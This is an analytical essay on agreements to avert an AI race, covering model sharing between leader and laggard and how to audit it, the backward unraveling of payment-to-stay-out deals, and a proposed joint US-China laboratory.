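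Companies seem to value this advantage. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's staff were using Anthropic's coding tool shortly before the launch of GPT-5.

According to the proposal, the rule would be much easier to check than full publication of research. Inspectors would only need to confirm that a model in wide use inside a company was also available to its rivals. They would not have to monitor data centres or researchers. The rule could begin within one country, though foreign companies could then keep automating their research without sharing anything.

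Sharing models removes the need to count, date or value discoveries. It also makes research gains easier for a rival to absorb. Cohen and Levinthal expected an innovation to spread faster when it is built into equipment than when users need expertise to apply it, and a model that anyone can instruct in plain English is close to the equipment case.

But the parties would have to check whether the rival was getting the same model. The author acknowledges that a company might serve a weakened version or charge an absurdly high price. Large differences would be easy to detect. If the internal version solved 60% of test tasks and the rival's version 40%, an auditor would need to run about 95 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the rival's version solved 55%, the auditor would need about 1,500 tasks on each. The auditor would also have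 to disguise the tests as ordinary requests, or the company could serve the full model only to the auditor.

Comparing the weights would show whether the two models were identical, but the company could still give its own staff faster answers, better tools or more computing time per question. It might also restrict its strongest model to a small team and claim the model was not yet in general use. The rule would therefore need to set limits on speed, price and quantity, and define internal use.

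The author expects the rule to speed up AI progress in the short term, because companies that had fallen behind could compete again. Companies would also still have a strong reason to improve coding models, which earn a lot of money from customers. The argument for a slowdown therefore seems doubtful, at least while customers are willing to pay for better coding models.

The rule also fits poorly with a bargain in which the laggard gives up dangerous research, because a model that is good at AI research is the tool the laggard would need to break its promise. The leader could refuse to help with such research, but it would have to read the laggard's requests to do so, and the laggard might not want to send its code and ideas to the leader's computers.

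The leader can also end access at any time, which makes sharing a model safer for the leader than handing over research. But a laggard that had only used the leader's model would have learned little about building its own. If the leader cut off access after several years, the laggard might be too far behind to race. Paying the laggard money creates the same weakness.

### Paying the laggard to stay out

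Stafford and Trager analyse payment in another extension of their model. The leader transfers wealth to the laggard and keeps all its discoveries, and the laggard does no research. The two sides can easily agree on how much money has changed hands, but the laggard has to worry that the leader will stop paying. The deal can unravel as follows:

1. The leader keeps making discoveries and shares none of them, so the gap grows.
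2. A larger gap makes the leader more likely to win a race, so it will pay less to avoid one.
3. At some point the laggard is so far behind that it would not race even without the money, and the leader can stop paying.
4. When the leader is one discovery away from that point, the laggard expects the payments to end soon. It would rather race while it still has a chance.
5. The leader foresees this and stops paying one discovery earlier. The laggard foresees that as well, and the same reasoning works backwards until neither side will sign at the start.

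Sharing research prevents this because it keeps the gap between the leader and its rivals the same. The leader has as much to fear from a race after its fiftieth discovery as after its first, so it still has a reason to keep its promise.

The fourth step depends on how quickly discoveries come. If the leader has a 40% chance of a discovery each period, as in the worked example, a laggard at that point can expect only about two and a half more periods of payment. If the chance were 2%, the laggard could expect 50 and might prefer to take the money. Stafford and Trager find that when lesser discoveries come quickly but TAI is probably a long way off, sharing research can work where payment fails.

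In other cases, only payment works. The third step assumes that a laggard with no hope of winning would give up, but it may want to continue because the smaller discoveries are valuable in themselves. That is true in the worked example, and its figures show why payment could succeed there even if the leader is too far ahead to share. (The calculation is not in the paper, and it ignores the small chance that the laggard would still win.)

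A distant laggard gains about 2.2 from each period of research, so it would need at least that much per period to stop. The leader loses about 3.7 from the same research, because it must split the benefits of the laggard's discoveries and also suffers from the laggard's failures. Any payment between 2.2 and 3.7 leaves both better off. The leader also has less reason to break this deal than a sharing deal, since it would save at most 3.7 by refusing to pay, compared with a gain of about 8.6 from refusing to share a discovery.

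Another advantage of payment is that the gap keeps growing, which makes the laggard less likely to try racing again if something unexpected makes it want to. But Stafford and Trager also find cases in which the leader stops paying after a while and the two sides race.

With payment, nobody has to define a research product, set a cut-off date or check whether the leader has withheld a discovery, but the parties have to agree on a price. The laggard's price depends on how likely it is to win and how much it could earn from its own research, so the parties still need some estimate of the gap. A laggard would have a reason to exaggerate its progress to charge more. Other countries might even start AI programmes hoping to be paid to stop.

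The laggard could also spend the money on chips and researchers to prepare for a race, although in the model wealth doesn't speed up research. Being paid also wouldn't help the laggard learn to use AI safely. An outside institution could hold several years of payments in advance and release them as long as the laggard kept its promise, which would make it harder for the leader to stop paying early. Both sides would have to trust that institution, and it would still need to find out whether the laggard was doing research in secret.

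### A joint laboratory

The parties could instead do the research together. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the United States and China merge two of their most successful AI companies and make the result the world's best lab. Their example is a merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek, called OpenSeek.

Goldstein and Salib considered a simpler agreement in which the two countries would share their best models with each other. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the country behind could catch up at once. But either country could secretly build a better model and share an inferior one. They argue that a joint laboratory would solve this problem as long as it remained at the frontier, because both countries would know they had access to the best models.

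Both governments would direct their AI investments to the laboratory, which would recruit the best researchers from each country. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese one. The two countries would also split inference compute (the computing power for running finished models) roughly equally, because otherwise one could run thousands of times more copies than the other. Goldstein and Salib expect the laboratory to be more careful about safety because neither country would fear falling behind.

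Neither side would have to deliver research to the other, so they would not need to count past discoveries or decide when each was due. Working side by side is also a much better way to pass on tacit knowledge than sending files. This arrangement differs from the bargain Stafford and Trager describe, because neither country would give up TAI and both would reach it at the same time.

The most serious objection is that a joint laboratory doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. Each country would have everything the laboratory discovered, so a secret national project could build on it, and even a small private improvement would put that country ahead. To be confident that the joint laboratory was the best in the world, both governments would have to compare its models with whatever else each country had and look for hidden data centres.

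The laboratory would also have to stay ahead of every other company. If the United States contributed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could still build something better, and China would have no right to it. The governments could restrict those companies or bring them into the merger, but a single laboratory would then control most frontier AI, with little competition and few independent researchers to check its work.

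It is also unclear why the leader would agree. In a technology-sharing bargain it keeps its lead and a guarantee of reaching TAI first, but here it would give up both. Goldstein and Salib answer that avoiding a war is worth more than a chance to dominate the world. That may be true, but a government that expects to win the race may disagree. The United States also currently restricts exports of the chips it would have to share.

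Companies' experience with joint research is not very encouraging either. Cohen and Levinthal cite research showing that joint research ventures were more typical of industries with mature technology than of fast-moving ones, and that ventures set up for basic research came under pressure to pursue short-term goals. They point out that members must also invest in their own research to use the venture's findings. For the United States and China, that would mean keeping national laboratories running, which would make a secret project easier to hide.

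The parties would still have to measure what each contributed. Money and chips are easier to count than discoveries, but a company's existing research is no easier to measure, and the stronger partner would want credit for bringing more of it. The parties would also have to keep checking that inference compute was divided equally, because each country could buy more chips or learn to run the same model more efficiently.
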